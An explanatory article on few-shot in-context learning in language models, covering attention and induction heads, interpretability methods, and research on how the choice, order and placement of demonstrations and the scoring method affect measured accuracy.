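# How the choice and order of demonstrations affect few-shot in-context learning and a model's internal representations

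## What a few-shot prompt is and how a transformer processes it

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task from instructions or worked examples in its prompt, without changes to its weights. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far, and its weights are the numbers it learns in training. Engineers used to adapt such models to each new task by training them further, typically on thousands of labelled examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) showed that a large model can often do a new task without further training, from a handful of examples placed before the question. The paper's model, GPT-3, had 175 billion weights and scored 64.3% on a set of trivia questions with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several.

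Each worked example in the prompt, usually an input with its answer, is a demonstration. The final question, which the model has to answer, is the query. A zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations and a few-shot prompt has a small number of them; Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100, as many as fitted into GPT-3's input. Here is one query in a zero-shot prompt:

```
Give the capital of the country.
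Japan →
```

And here it is in a few-shot prompt:

```
France → Paris
Kenya → Nairobi
Peru → Lima
Japan →
```

The correct continuation of both prompts is "Tokyo." The second prompt has no instruction, so the model has to infer the task from the three pairs. None of the pairs mentions Japan or Tokyo, so the demonstrations cannot be supplying the answer.

Researchers use "zero-shot" differently. Brown and colleagues include an instruction in a zero-shot prompt, while *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses only the query, such as "Japan →". The paper tested GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on six simple tasks that included matching countries to capitals. It kept only queries that GPT-J answers correctly after ten demonstrations, and without demonstrations the model got 5.5% of them right. So the model had the facts, but a word and an arrow did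 not specify which fact to produce. This ambiguity accounts for part of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores in such experiments, and an instruction might remove some of it.

Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its demonstrations or recognises one from training. Either way, the choice and order of demonstrations can change accuracy by a wide margin. Because the weights stay the same, the explanation has to lie in what the model computes from the prompt.

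### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Modern language models are almost all transformers, a design that dates from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Processing starts with software that splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers and uses 12,288 numbers per token. The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is that token's hidden state. (Papers on model internals often write "residual stream" for the same vectors followed from layer to layer.)

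Every layer adds two things to the hidden states. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how models compute their outputs, and leaving out some rescaling steps:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden states after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the hidden states after the attention term is added. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. Because layers add to the hidden states rather than overwriting them, information written early stays available unless a later layer cancels it.

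After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the few-shot prompt above, the final token is the arrow after "Japan". Any information from earlier tokens that favours "Tokyo" over "Lima" must therefore have reached the arrow's hidden state by then, and only attention can move it there.

### Attention and the causal mask

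A layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. From each token's hidden state a head computes a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$, using three matrices that it acquired in training. (The query vector has nothing to do with the query at the end of the prompt. The clash of names is unfortunate but universal.) To update token $i$, the head compares that token's query vector with the key vector of each token $j$:

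$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Dividing by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in each query and key vector, keeps long vectors from producing extreme scores. The second formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head uses these weights to average the value vectors, multiplies the average by one more matrix, and adds the result to token $i$'s hidden state. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the query and key vectors determine where information comes from, while the value vectors and the last matrix separately determine what information moves.

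GPT-style language models add a causal mask. Before the softmax, the model sets the attention score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight exactly zero, so a token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens.

In a small example with made-up numbers, the tokens are "Peru", "→" and "Lima", and a head's query and key vectors are single numbers, so the divisor is 1. The keys are 1, 0 and 0.5. The value vectors are (10, 0) for "Peru", (0, 0) for the arrow and (0, 10) for "Lima", so the first number stands for Peru and the second for Lima. If the query at "Lima" is 2, its scores are 2 × 1 = 2, 2 × 0 = 0 and 2 × 0.5 = 1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which sum to 11.11, and dividing by the sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If the query at the arrow is 1, its scores would be 1, 0 and 0.5, but the mask removes the last one, and the softmax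 divides the weight between the first two.

| Token receiving the update | Weight on "Peru" | Weight on "→" | Weight on "Lima" | Average of the values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 1 | 0 | 0 | (10, 0) |
| → | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | (7.3, 0) |
| Lima | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | (6.7, 2.4) |

If the last matrix leaves vectors unchanged, the head adds (6.7, 2.4) to the hidden state of "Lima", which now holds information about Peru. The hidden state of "Peru" holds nothing about Lima at any layer. If the two words were in the opposite order, information could pass only from "Lima" to "Peru". Likewise, the second demonstration can take in information from the first, but not the reverse.

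This movement of information from one token's hidden state into another's is called token mixing. Attention weights alone don't show how much mixing happens. In the arrow's row of the table, the arrow puts a weight of 0.27 on itself but gets nothing from it, because its value vector is zero. In real models, too, attention weights correlate only weakly with how much a token matters to the output, according to work that Barez and colleagues review.

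### The induction circuit

Two attention heads in different layers can together do what neither can do alone. Elhage and colleagues analyzed transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs, and found pairs of heads that continue a repeated pattern. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the prompt, the pair predicts B when A appears again.

In the sequence A B … A, a previous-token head in the first layer attends from each token to the one immediately before it. At B, it adds information to the hidden state recording that A came before. In the second layer, a copying head, which is the induction head itself, acts at the second A. Its query vector there matches the key vectors of tokens marked as preceded by A, so it attends to B, copies B's identity into the second A's hidden state, and raises the probability of B as the next token. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context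 Learning* (2025) explains that one layer would not be enough because B and the second A share no information until the previous-token head has acted.

The induction circuit works for any A and B, including random tokens that never occurred together in training, which makes it a plausible building block for in-context learning. It cannot answer the query about Japan by itself, because "Japan" appears only once in that prompt and there is no earlier continuation to copy. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that large models contain a looser version that matches similar tokens as well as identical ones, and that this version accounts for most in-context learning. They studied 34 transformers during training and found that induction heads form early, in the same narrow window in which in-context learning improves sharply.

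There are two reasons to be cautious about the results in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads". The paper defines in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is broader than accuracy on a few-shot task. Its evidence is causal for small models but, by its own grading, mostly correlational for large ones. Todd and colleagues later traced few-shot performance to heads that carry a "function vector", a compact signal for the task, and not all of those heads behave like induction heads.

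### Probes, patching and ablation

Research on what demonstrations do inside a model often uses three tools, the simplest of which is the linear probe. A researcher collects hidden states, labels each with some property (say, the continent of the country in the query), and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the hidden state. If the classifier succeeds on new cases, the property can be read from the hidden states. Even a simple classifier can memorise labels, so careful researchers also train a probe on randomly assigned labels and report how much more accurate the real probe is.

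Activation patching changes the computation instead of only reading from it. Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, illustrate it with a sentence in which John and Mary go to the park and John passes the bottle to someone. The model continues with "Mary". With "Anne" in Mary's place, it continues with "Anne". The researcher now runs the Anne version again, but overwrites a hidden state at one layer with its counterpart from the Mary run. If the answer flips back to "Mary", that hidden state carried the name on which the answer depends. Suppose the flip happens at the name's own position in early layers and at the final token in late ones. Then attention moved the name somewhere in between. To put a number on such effects, researchers usually compare a score $M$, for instance the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one, with and without the replacement:

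$$\text{effect of } S = M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{run with the activity of } S \text{ replaced})$$

$S$ can be a hidden state, a head or a group of heads.

Ablation removes a component by setting its output to zero or to its average over many other prompts. Dutta and colleagues used averages because zeros disrupted the computation of Llama-2 7B, a model from Meta. A good ablation also needs a comparison. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing all induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance on synthetic sequences. A model of 3 billion weights stayed above chance but did far worse than before. Zeroing the same number of other heads, picked at random, made little difference. Without that comparison, the drop might only show that removing that many heads of any kind harms a model. A small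 effect is harder to interpret, because other heads sometimes compensate for a missing one.

### Encoded is not the same as used

Information is encoded if someone can read it from the hidden states, and used if the model's answer depends on it. A probe can show that information is encoded, but not whether the model uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of this that is small enough to check by hand.

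Their network adds three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$. It has three internal units, which compute $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. The output weights the second unit by 1 and the other two by 0. For the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the first unit recovers $i+j$ perfectly for every input. To test whether the network uses this value, we can patch the first unit, replacing its 3 with the 9 it holds for the input (4, 5, 6). If the network computed its answer by adding the first unit to $k$, the output would change to 9 + 3 = 12. The output stays at 6, so the first unit encodes $i+j$ but has no effect on the answer.

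Trained models show the same gap. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained probes for several grammatical properties in BERT, an older language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They then deleted from the final hidden states every direction the probes relied on and measured how well BERT still predicted words. A probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but deleting that information left word-prediction accuracy at 94%. A probe for detailed parts of speech was 89.5% accurate, and deleting that information cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%.

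The second figure somewhat overstates the effect. The deletion removed 585 of the 768 dimensions in each vector, and removing 585 at random already lowered accuracy to 56%. The amount of deletion does not explain the further drop of 44 points. The phrase result is also limited, because BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers and only carried the information forward. More generally, it is harder to prove that a model doesn't use information than that it does, because a model can hold the same information in two places, so that deleting one copy changes nothing.

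GPT-J's weights are the same when it fails on a bare query and when it succeeds after ten demonstrations, so the difference must arise while it processes the prompt. First, demonstrations might change what the model encodes, so that the hidden state of "Japan" represents the country's capital more clearly. Second, they might change how information moves, so that attention carries to the final arrow information that would otherwise have stayed at "Japan". Third, the capital might be encoded, and might even reach the arrow, with or without demonstrations, which would then change only whether the later layers use it. A probe that read the capital more accurately after demonstrations would favour the first explanation, and patching at successive layers could test the second. Evidence for the third would require both a probe that reads the capital equally well in either prompt and an intervention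 on that representation that changes the answer only when the demonstrations are present.

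## Sensitivity to which demonstrations are chosen, their order and their place

The choice of demonstrations in a few-shot prompt, their order and their place in the prompt can each change a model's accuracy. Choice sensitivity is how much accuracy varies when the set of demonstrations changes but the rule for ordering them stays fixed. Order sensitivity is how much accuracy varies when the same demonstrations are reordered.

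Some papers use "order sensitivity" for a different effect, sensitivity to the order of items within the query, which can occur without any demonstrations. In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) reordered these items, for instance by swapping two answers that GPT-4o mini had to compare. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.56 to 0.51 without demonstrations and from 0.55 to 0.48 with them.

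### Early results with GPT-3

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrate Before Use* that the prompt's format, the choice of demonstrations and their order could change GPT-3's accuracy from near chance to near the best results of the time. Reordering the demonstrations changed accuracy from 54% to 93% in a sentiment task, where the model labels a text positive or negative, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers propose bias fix for GPT-3 and other language models*.

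*Calibrate Before Use* attributes this sensitivity to GPT-3's bias towards certain answers whatever the query. The model favoured labels that were frequent among the demonstrations, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training text. To correct this, contextual calibration first gives the model the same demonstrations with a meaningless query such as "N/A". If the model still favours "positive", the bias must come from the prompt or from training, and the method rescales the answer probabilities to cancel it. This raised accuracy by up to 30 points.

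Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2022), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, studied order alone and found large effects at every model size they tried. No particular subset of demonstrations was responsible, and a good order for one model was not reliably good for another. To find good orders without labelled data, they had the model generate artificial test inputs and preferred orders under which its answers were not concentrated on one label. This gave a relative improvement of 13% across eleven classification tasks.

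### Separating choice from order

Neither of these studies settled whether choice or order matters more. A naive comparison can't settle it either, because a new set of demonstrations has to come in some order, and the old order is not defined for it. If accuracy changes, the cause could be the new examples, their order, or both.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, solved this by giving every set a default ordering. For classification tasks, they grouped the demonstrations by label, then sorted both the labels and the examples within each label alphabetically. For tasks with free-form answers, they sorted all the demonstrations alphabetically. A permutation is then a rule, such as "move the third item in the default ordering to the front", that applies to any set of the same size.

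The table below shows invented accuracies, in percent, for three sets in three orders.

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Standard deviation across orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 60 | 64 | 68 | 4 |
| Set B | 66 | 72 | 60 | 6 |
| Set C | 72 | 68 | 64 | 4 |
| **Standard deviation across sets** | 6 | 4 | 4 | |

A researcher who changes both the demonstrations and their order may wrongly credit the whole gain in accuracy to the demonstrations. Suppose accuracy is 60% with set A in order 1 and 72% with set B in order 2. If set B in order 1 scores 66%, changing the set added 6 points and reordering set B added the other 6.

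The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their mean. Set A has a mean of 64, so its scores deviate by −4, 0 and 4. The squares of these deviations add up to 32. Dividing by 2, one less than the number of scores, gives 16, and the standard deviation is the square root of 16, which is 4.

With $a_{ij}$ for the accuracy of set $i$ in order $j$, and with $M$ sets and $P$ orders, the two measures are

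$$\text{order sensitivity} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathrm{std}(a_{i1},\dots,a_{iP}), \qquad \text{choice sensitivity} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} \mathrm{std}(a_{1j},\dots,a_{Mj})$$

In the invented table, order sensitivity is (4 + 6 + 4)/3 = 4.67 points and choice sensitivity is (6 + 4 + 4)/3 = 4.67 points. Li and colleagues call the second measure "selection sensitivity" and divide it by order sensitivity to get a ratio $r$, which is exactly 1 here.

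That ratio is easy to over-read. Averaged over the orders, the three sets score 64, 66 and 68. Averaged over the sets, the three orders score 66, 68 and 64. So no set is much better than another in general, and neither is any order. Most of the variation comes from particular pairings, such as set B doing well in order 2 and badly in order 3. One can write this as

$$a_{ij} = \mu + s_i + o_j + e_{ij}$$

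where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $s_i$ is what set $i$ adds in any order, $o_j$ is what order $j$ adds for any set, and $e_{ij}$ is what remains for that pairing. Along a row, $s_i$ is constant, so the spread reflects $o_j$ and $e_{ij}$. Down a column, it reflects $s_i$ and $e_{ij}$. The pairing term is in both measures, and when it is large it pulls $r$ towards 1. A ratio near 1 therefore means that reordering a given set moves accuracy about as much as replacing the set. It does not mean that good orders exist independently of the demonstrations in them.

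### What "Order Matters" found

Li and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano and fourteen open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and DeepSeek families, with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. For each model and dataset, they drew ten sets of demonstrations, put each set into ten orders, and measured accuracy on 500 test questions. For classification, they used twice as many demonstrations as there were labels. The spreads below are in percentage points, averaged over the models.

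| Dataset | Task | Demonstrations | Order | Choice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | News topic, 4 labels | 8 | 2.73 | 2.75 | 1.01 |
| NYT-Topics | News topic, 9 labels | 18 | 2.29 | 2.23 | 0.97 |
| NYT-Locations | News location, 10 labels | 20 | 1.89 | 2.16 | 1.14 |
| DBPedia | Encyclopedia category, 14 labels | 28 | 2.68 | 3.08 | 1.15 |
| MMLU | Exam questions, 4 options | 8 | 1.72 | 2.06 | 1.20 |
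| GSM8K | School mathematics | 8 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 1.58 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 8 | 1.68 | 2.23 | 1.33 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 8 | – | – | – |

The eighth dataset, MMLU-Pro, was used only in the search for good orders. Over all models and datasets, order sensitivity averaged 1.97 points and choice sensitivity 2.25, about 14% more. These figures are a good reason to stop treating the order of demonstrations as a detail, as much earlier work did while concentrating on which ones to choose.

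On average, choice sensitivity exceeded order sensitivity by 9% in classification and by 46% in mathematics. The gap may be larger in mathematics because the content of a worked solution matters more than the content of a labelled news item, but it may also result from the default ordering. In classification, the same permutation gives every set a similar sequence of labels. In mathematics, it only arranges the problems by alphabetical rank, which has little to do with their content. Then $o_j$ is close to zero, the whole order effect is in $e_{ij}$, and choice sensitivity includes that effect plus any effect of the sets themselves. Choice sensitivity should therefore be larger almost by construction, and it was for all fourteen open models on both mathematics datasets. GPT-5 Nano was the only exception.

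Larger models were often less sensitive to order, but not always. Order sensitivity fell from 2.23 points in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 1.19 in the largest, and from 2.04 to 1.15 between the two Gemma-2 models. In Llama 3, it rose from 1.84 points at 1 billion weights to 2.77 at 8 billion. GPT-5 Nano had the lowest ratio, 0.85, so order mattered more relative to choice than for any other model, but its order sensitivity of 2.34 points was below that of both DeepSeek models. Li and colleagues did not test full-size commercial models.

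The 39-point swing on GPT-3 is the difference between a very good and a very bad order, whereas 1.97 is a standard deviation. The best and worst of ten scores from a bell-shaped distribution typically lie about three standard deviations apart, which is roughly 6 points here. The typical effect in these newer models is therefore far smaller than the GPT-3 swing, although the tasks and the number of demonstrations also differ. Order sensitivity was below 3 points in 87 of the 105 combinations of model and dataset.

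Order can still have large effects, however. On DBPedia, order sensitivity was 8.8 points for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and 6.1 points for GPT-5 Nano. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) tested larger numbers of demonstrations and found that accuracy varied little across five random orders in classification but remained unstable in reasoning tasks.

A spread of one percentage point between orders may be due to chance. If a model is equally likely to get each of 100 of the 500 test questions right or wrong whenever the prompt changes, the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.25} = 5$, which is one percentage point. Many of the stronger models had order sensitivities close to that. Finding out whether an order is actually better requires selecting it on some questions and testing it on others.

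### Searching for a good order

Li and colleagues tested whether the differences between orders were due to chance. They scored 128 random permutations of the demonstrations on a development set of 1,000 labelled questions, then evaluated the best one on the 500 test questions. If the differences were due to chance, that order would do no better on the test set than an average one.

The order picked on the development set did better than an average order in most cases. On NYT-Topics, the published figures for twelve models average 51.1% for an average order, 55.8% for the picked order and 56.9% for the best of the 128 orders on the test set itself. The search therefore achieved about 80% of the possible gain. On GSM8K, the averages across eleven models are 42.6% for an average order, 44.3% for the picked order and 46.4% for the best order, so the search achieved about 45% of the gain. Part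 of the remaining gap could not have been closed, because the best order on the test set scored well partly by luck on those 500 questions.

The paper summarizes its results more favorably, reporting that the picked order reached over 98% of the best order's accuracy in classification after 16 to 32 permutations, and over 95% in free-form tasks after 64 to 100. But an average order often scores nearly as well. For Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights on DBPedia, the average order scored 77.4% and the best 80.0%, so a random order reached, on average, about 97% of the best order's accuracy. In one case, Gemma 7B on DBPedia, the picked order did worse than the average order, scoring 83.8% against 84.7%.

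Llama 3.1 8B, the model whose results varied most, also gained the most. It averaged 32.6% on DBPedia and reached 63.7% with the picked order. A Llama model less than half its size averaged 77.9% on the same task, so the 8B model could probably sort encyclopedia entries, but something about most of the prompts, perhaps the form of answer they elicited, kept it from doing so.

A search like this requires labelled data and computation. Performance levelled off at about 250 development questions, but testing 128 orders on 250 questions still takes 32,000 answers for one set of demonstrations. A developer who has 250 labelled examples could also use them to pick better demonstrations. Lu and colleagues had already objected that a labelled development set departs from the few-shot setting, so they had the model generate its own.

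An order found by search on one dataset also doesn't carry over to another. When Li and colleagues applied the best permutation for MATH to GSM8K, nine models averaged 40.0%, the same as with a random order, compared with 43.9% for GSM8K's own best permutation. Applying GSM8K's best permutation to MATH gave 14.5%, compared with 14.8% for a random order and 18.8% for MATH's own best. They conclude that good orders are specific to a dataset, but the experiment covers only permutations of an alphabetical list, which one would hardly expect to transfer. A rule based on the problems themselves, such as placing the hardest last, might transfer better, but the experiment does not test one. Researchers are still developing search methods. *PLR* (2026), for instance, applies the Plackett-Luce model, a probability distribution over rankings, to the ordering of demonstrations.

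### Moving the whole block

So far the demonstrations have stayed in one place while their content or order changed. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, did the opposite. They kept five demonstrations in a fixed order and moved the whole block. Chat models usually receive a system prompt, which holds general instructions, followed by the user's message, which holds the query. That gives four natural places:

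- the start of the system prompt, before the instructions
- the end of the system prompt, after the instructions
- the start of the user's message, before the query, which is the usual place
- the end of the user's message, after the query

They tested ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on eight tasks, with 200 test questions per task. They used two measures. Accuracy change is the score with demonstrations in a given place minus the zero-shot score. Prediction change is the share of queries whose answer changes when the block moves away from its usual place:

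$$\Delta_{\text{acc}} = \text{score}_{\text{place}} - \text{score}_{\text{zero-shot}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{pred}} = \frac{\text{number of changed answers}}{\text{number of queries}}$$

Two generated summaries are almost never identical, so a summary counted as changed when its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, moved by more than 0.05.

Averaging the ten models' published scores gives the table below. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

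| Task | Start of system prompt | End of system prompt | Before the query | After the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68.8 | 69.4 | 68.7 | 45.0 |
| ARC (science questions) | 79.5 | 81.0 | 79.7 | 74.0 |
| AG News (news topics) | 80.4 | 80.5 | 79.6 | 77.3 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another) | 34.1 | 34.0 | 33.3 | 33.0 |
| SQuAD (answers from a passage, exact match) | 62.7 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 46.7 |
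| CNN/DailyMail (summaries, ROUGE-L) | 24.7 | 24.4 | 24.5 | 17.6 |
| XSum (one-sentence summaries, ROUGE-L) | 19.8 | 21.9 | 22.7 | 14.7 |

Cobbina and Zhou describe their result as a preference for demonstrations early in the prompt. The averages support a narrower claim. Demonstrations after the query do worse than demonstrations before it, by a large margin on MMLU and SQuAD. Among the three places before the query there is little to choose, and on XSum the earliest of them is the worst. The paper's significance tests on MMLU agree: placement after the query was significantly worse than each alternative, and the other three did not differ significantly. (MNLI contributes nothing either way, because guessing among its three answers already scores about 33%.)

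Moving the demonstrations from before the query to after it generally lowers accuracy less in the largest models. On MMLU, Llama 3 fell from 57% to 23% at 3 billion parameters, but only from 81% to 77% at 70 billion. Qwen fell from 69% to 41% at 7 billion parameters and rose from 81% to 82% at 72 billion. Larger models don't always lose less, though. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters lost only one point, while Mistral's larger 8x7B model fell from 56% to 12%.

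Placing demonstrations late in the prompt sometimes improves performance. On BookSum, where each prompt contains about 23,000 tokens of book chapters and summaries, Qwen 72B's ROUGE-L rose from 9.9 to 16.9 when the demonstrations came last, and Llama 3 70B's rose from 9.1 to 13.4. Smaller models showed no consistent pattern. Llama 3 3B's score dropped from 17.5 to 10.2, while Qwen 7B's rose slightly.

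The best of the three early positions also varied by model. Llama 3 70B tended to do best with the demonstrations directly before the query, and Qwen 1.5B did best with them in the system prompt. On AG News, the smallest Qwen scored 76% with demonstrations at the start of the system prompt and 69% with them before the query. However, with 200 questions, differences of two or three points in a single model are hard to distinguish from chance.

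The worst case was Cohere's 8-billion-parameter model on MMLU, which fell from 93% to 5%. The paper gives the largest swing as 20 points in one passage and 50 in another, but its scores show 88. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, so failing to benefit from the demonstrations can't by itself explain a score of 5%. Perhaps the model answers the last demonstration instead of the query, or writes something that the scoring program can't match to an option. In either case, the score would be weak evidence of whether the model could answer the exam question.

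Placement can also matter in prompts without demonstrations. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) compared 21 models on reading comprehension with the passage either before or after the question and its options. Adding demonstrations helped only marginally. Cobbina and Zhou suggest that the causal mask and regularities in the models' training data both contribute to the effect of where demonstrations are placed, but their experiments do not separate the two.

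### Stable accuracy can hide changed answers

Accuracy is a total, and gains and losses cancel in it. If moving the demonstrations corrects a share $g$ of the answers and spoils a share $l$, accuracy changes by $g - l$, while at least $g + l$ of the answers have changed. (The true share can be higher, since a model may replace one wrong answer with another.)

When Cobbina and Zhou moved the demonstrations from their usual place to the start of the system prompt, the share of Mistral 8x7B's CNN/DailyMail summaries counted as correct rose from 47% to 52%. The move changed 37% of the summaries from wrong to right and 32% from right to wrong, so 69% changed status. Placing the demonstrations after the query produced a 6-point gain and changed the status of 99.5%. These percentages probably exaggerate the effect, because a cut-off on a continuous score can turn small differences in score into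 changes of status. On AG News, which has definite labels, moving the demonstrations still changed up to 45.5% of the smallest Qwen model's answers.

Changes in individual answers matter little for measuring benchmark performance if overall accuracy is steady, but they matter to someone who relies on the answer to one particular question. They are also more informative than accuracy for research on what demonstrations do inside a model, because two prompts with equal accuracy may lead to quite different computations.

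Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, use a measure that registers such changes directly. Let $p_i$ be the share of prompt versions in which a model answers question $i$ correctly, and $\bar p$ the average of $p_i$ over all questions. The total variance of right and wrong answers then splits in two:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{differences between questions}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{mean}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]}_{\text{changes between prompts}}$$

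Two models can both score 50% on every version of a test even though only one of them answers consistently. The consistent model always gets the same half of the questions right, so every $p_i$ is 0 or 1, the first term is 0.25 and the second is 0. The other model gets each question right in half of the versions, so every $p_i$ is 0.5, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.25.

Romanou and colleagues found that differences between prompts accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models they tested, and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A single alteration to the prompts changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. They ran each prompt only once, so these shares of variance also include any randomness in the model's output and are upper limits on the effect of the prompt.

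*Brittlebench* altered the question, using typos, extra spaces, added punctuation, paraphrases and similar changes, but did not vary the choice or order of demonstrations. The same formula would work for those variations if $p_i$ were the share of demonstration sets, or of orders, in which the model answers question $i$ correctly. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) does alter the demonstrations, while preserving the task, in sentiment classification, logic and mathematical word problems. Other evaluations still keep the demonstrations fixed, including *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026), which gave its models 100, 200 or 300 of them. In the invented table above, this would amount to reporting one cell per configuration, and adding test questions would not show how much the neighbouring cells differ.

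### How much comes from the scoring method

A scoring program can mark a correct answer wrong if its form is unexpected. If the form varies with the prompt, the model will appear sensitive to the prompt even where the substance of its answers has not changed.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's apparent sensitivity to prompt wording depends on the scoring method. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve differently worded instructions, and scored the answers in two ways. For multiple-choice tests, the conventional method compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options. In the alternative, the model wrote its answer and a second language model judged whether it matched the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the twelve instructions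 under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Using the judge also made the rankings of four open models more consistent across instructions, raising the correlation between them from 0.30 to 0.92, out of a maximum of 1.

On MATH, however, conventional scoring gave results about as stable as the judge's. The scoring program simplified algebraic expressions before comparing them.

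Some of the sensitivity remains even with better scoring, though. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions per benchmark, each answered under all twelve instructions. For 73% of the questions, the twelve answers were all right or all wrong. For the other 27%, the model was right under some wordings of the instruction and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, that share was 48%. Hua and colleagues read the high agreement as evidence that prompts hardly matter. This is fair for average accuracy, but individual answers still change with the prompt, and the gains and losses again cancel out in the average.

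*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses another method to avoid answer matching. It measures how much a small change of template alters the joint influence of parts of the input on the model's output. Across 50 open models, this measure agreed well with how consistent the models' answers were, which suggests that the inconsistency is not just a product of scoring.

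Hua and colleagues varied instructions, so their figures don't carry over directly to demonstrations. Demonstrations show the model what form an answer should take, which should make mismatches rarer, at least when they come before the query. Scores with the demonstrations after the query look more open to the objection. Cobbina and Zhou asked for answers in a structured format and classed output their program couldn't match to a label as "other". They scored GSM8K, where the answer is a number, by word overlap, and Llama 3 70B's score rose from 12 to 42 when the demonstrations moved behind the query. That rise may well reflect a change in how the model phrased its answers rather than better arithmetic. *Order Matters* scored free-form tasks by exact match or within a numerical tolerance, so some of the orders it picked could likewise have scored higher simply because they elicited answers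 in the expected form. Rescoring the same outputs with a judge would show how much of the spread remains.

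## Few-shot against zero-shot: how many demonstrations help, and when they harm

The choice and order of demonstrations matter only if a prompt with demonstrations scores higher than a zero-shot prompt. The zero-shot score is hard to measure because a model without demonstrations may write out its reasoning even when the prompt asks for only the answer.

In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked 29 open models to give only the answers to GSM8K's school mathematics problems. On average, 43.7% of the replies ran past 16 tokens anyway, and most of these long replies contained reasoning. Five demonstrations that gave only questions and answers cut the share of long replies to 4.0%, and accuracy fell by 5.67 points. When the researchers forced direct answers, by writing the opening of each reply and stopping the model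 after 16 more tokens, the same demonstrations raised accuracy by 2.87 points. The demonstrations apparently helped the models answer in one step, but when the models were free to reason, they also led them to skip the reasoning, which lowered accuracy by more than the help raised it.

### What a demonstration can supply

A demonstration can show the answer format, the possible labels, which task to perform, or a rule that the model could not otherwise know. An instruction can usually convey the format, labels and task just as well, and adding one might have been enough for GPT-J's bare query "Japan →".

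*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that much of the apparent gain from adding examples can come from following the answer format. The researchers gave three models GSM8K problems with up to 16 solved examples. Each example had a special marker before the final number, and the scoring program looked for that marker. With one example, Qwen2.5 7B scored 3.0%. Adding an instruction about the format raised this to 83.3%, higher than the 81.1% it scored with 16 examples and no instruction. When the model was instead prompted to return only its final number, it scored 86.9% with one example. It could already solve most of the problems, so the rise from 3.0% to 81.1% came from better compliance with the format.

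Sometimes an instruction works better than an example. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), models label a text and extract the words that support each label. Adding better instructions to one demonstration raised the score for the extracted words by 17 points and the label scores by about 5.

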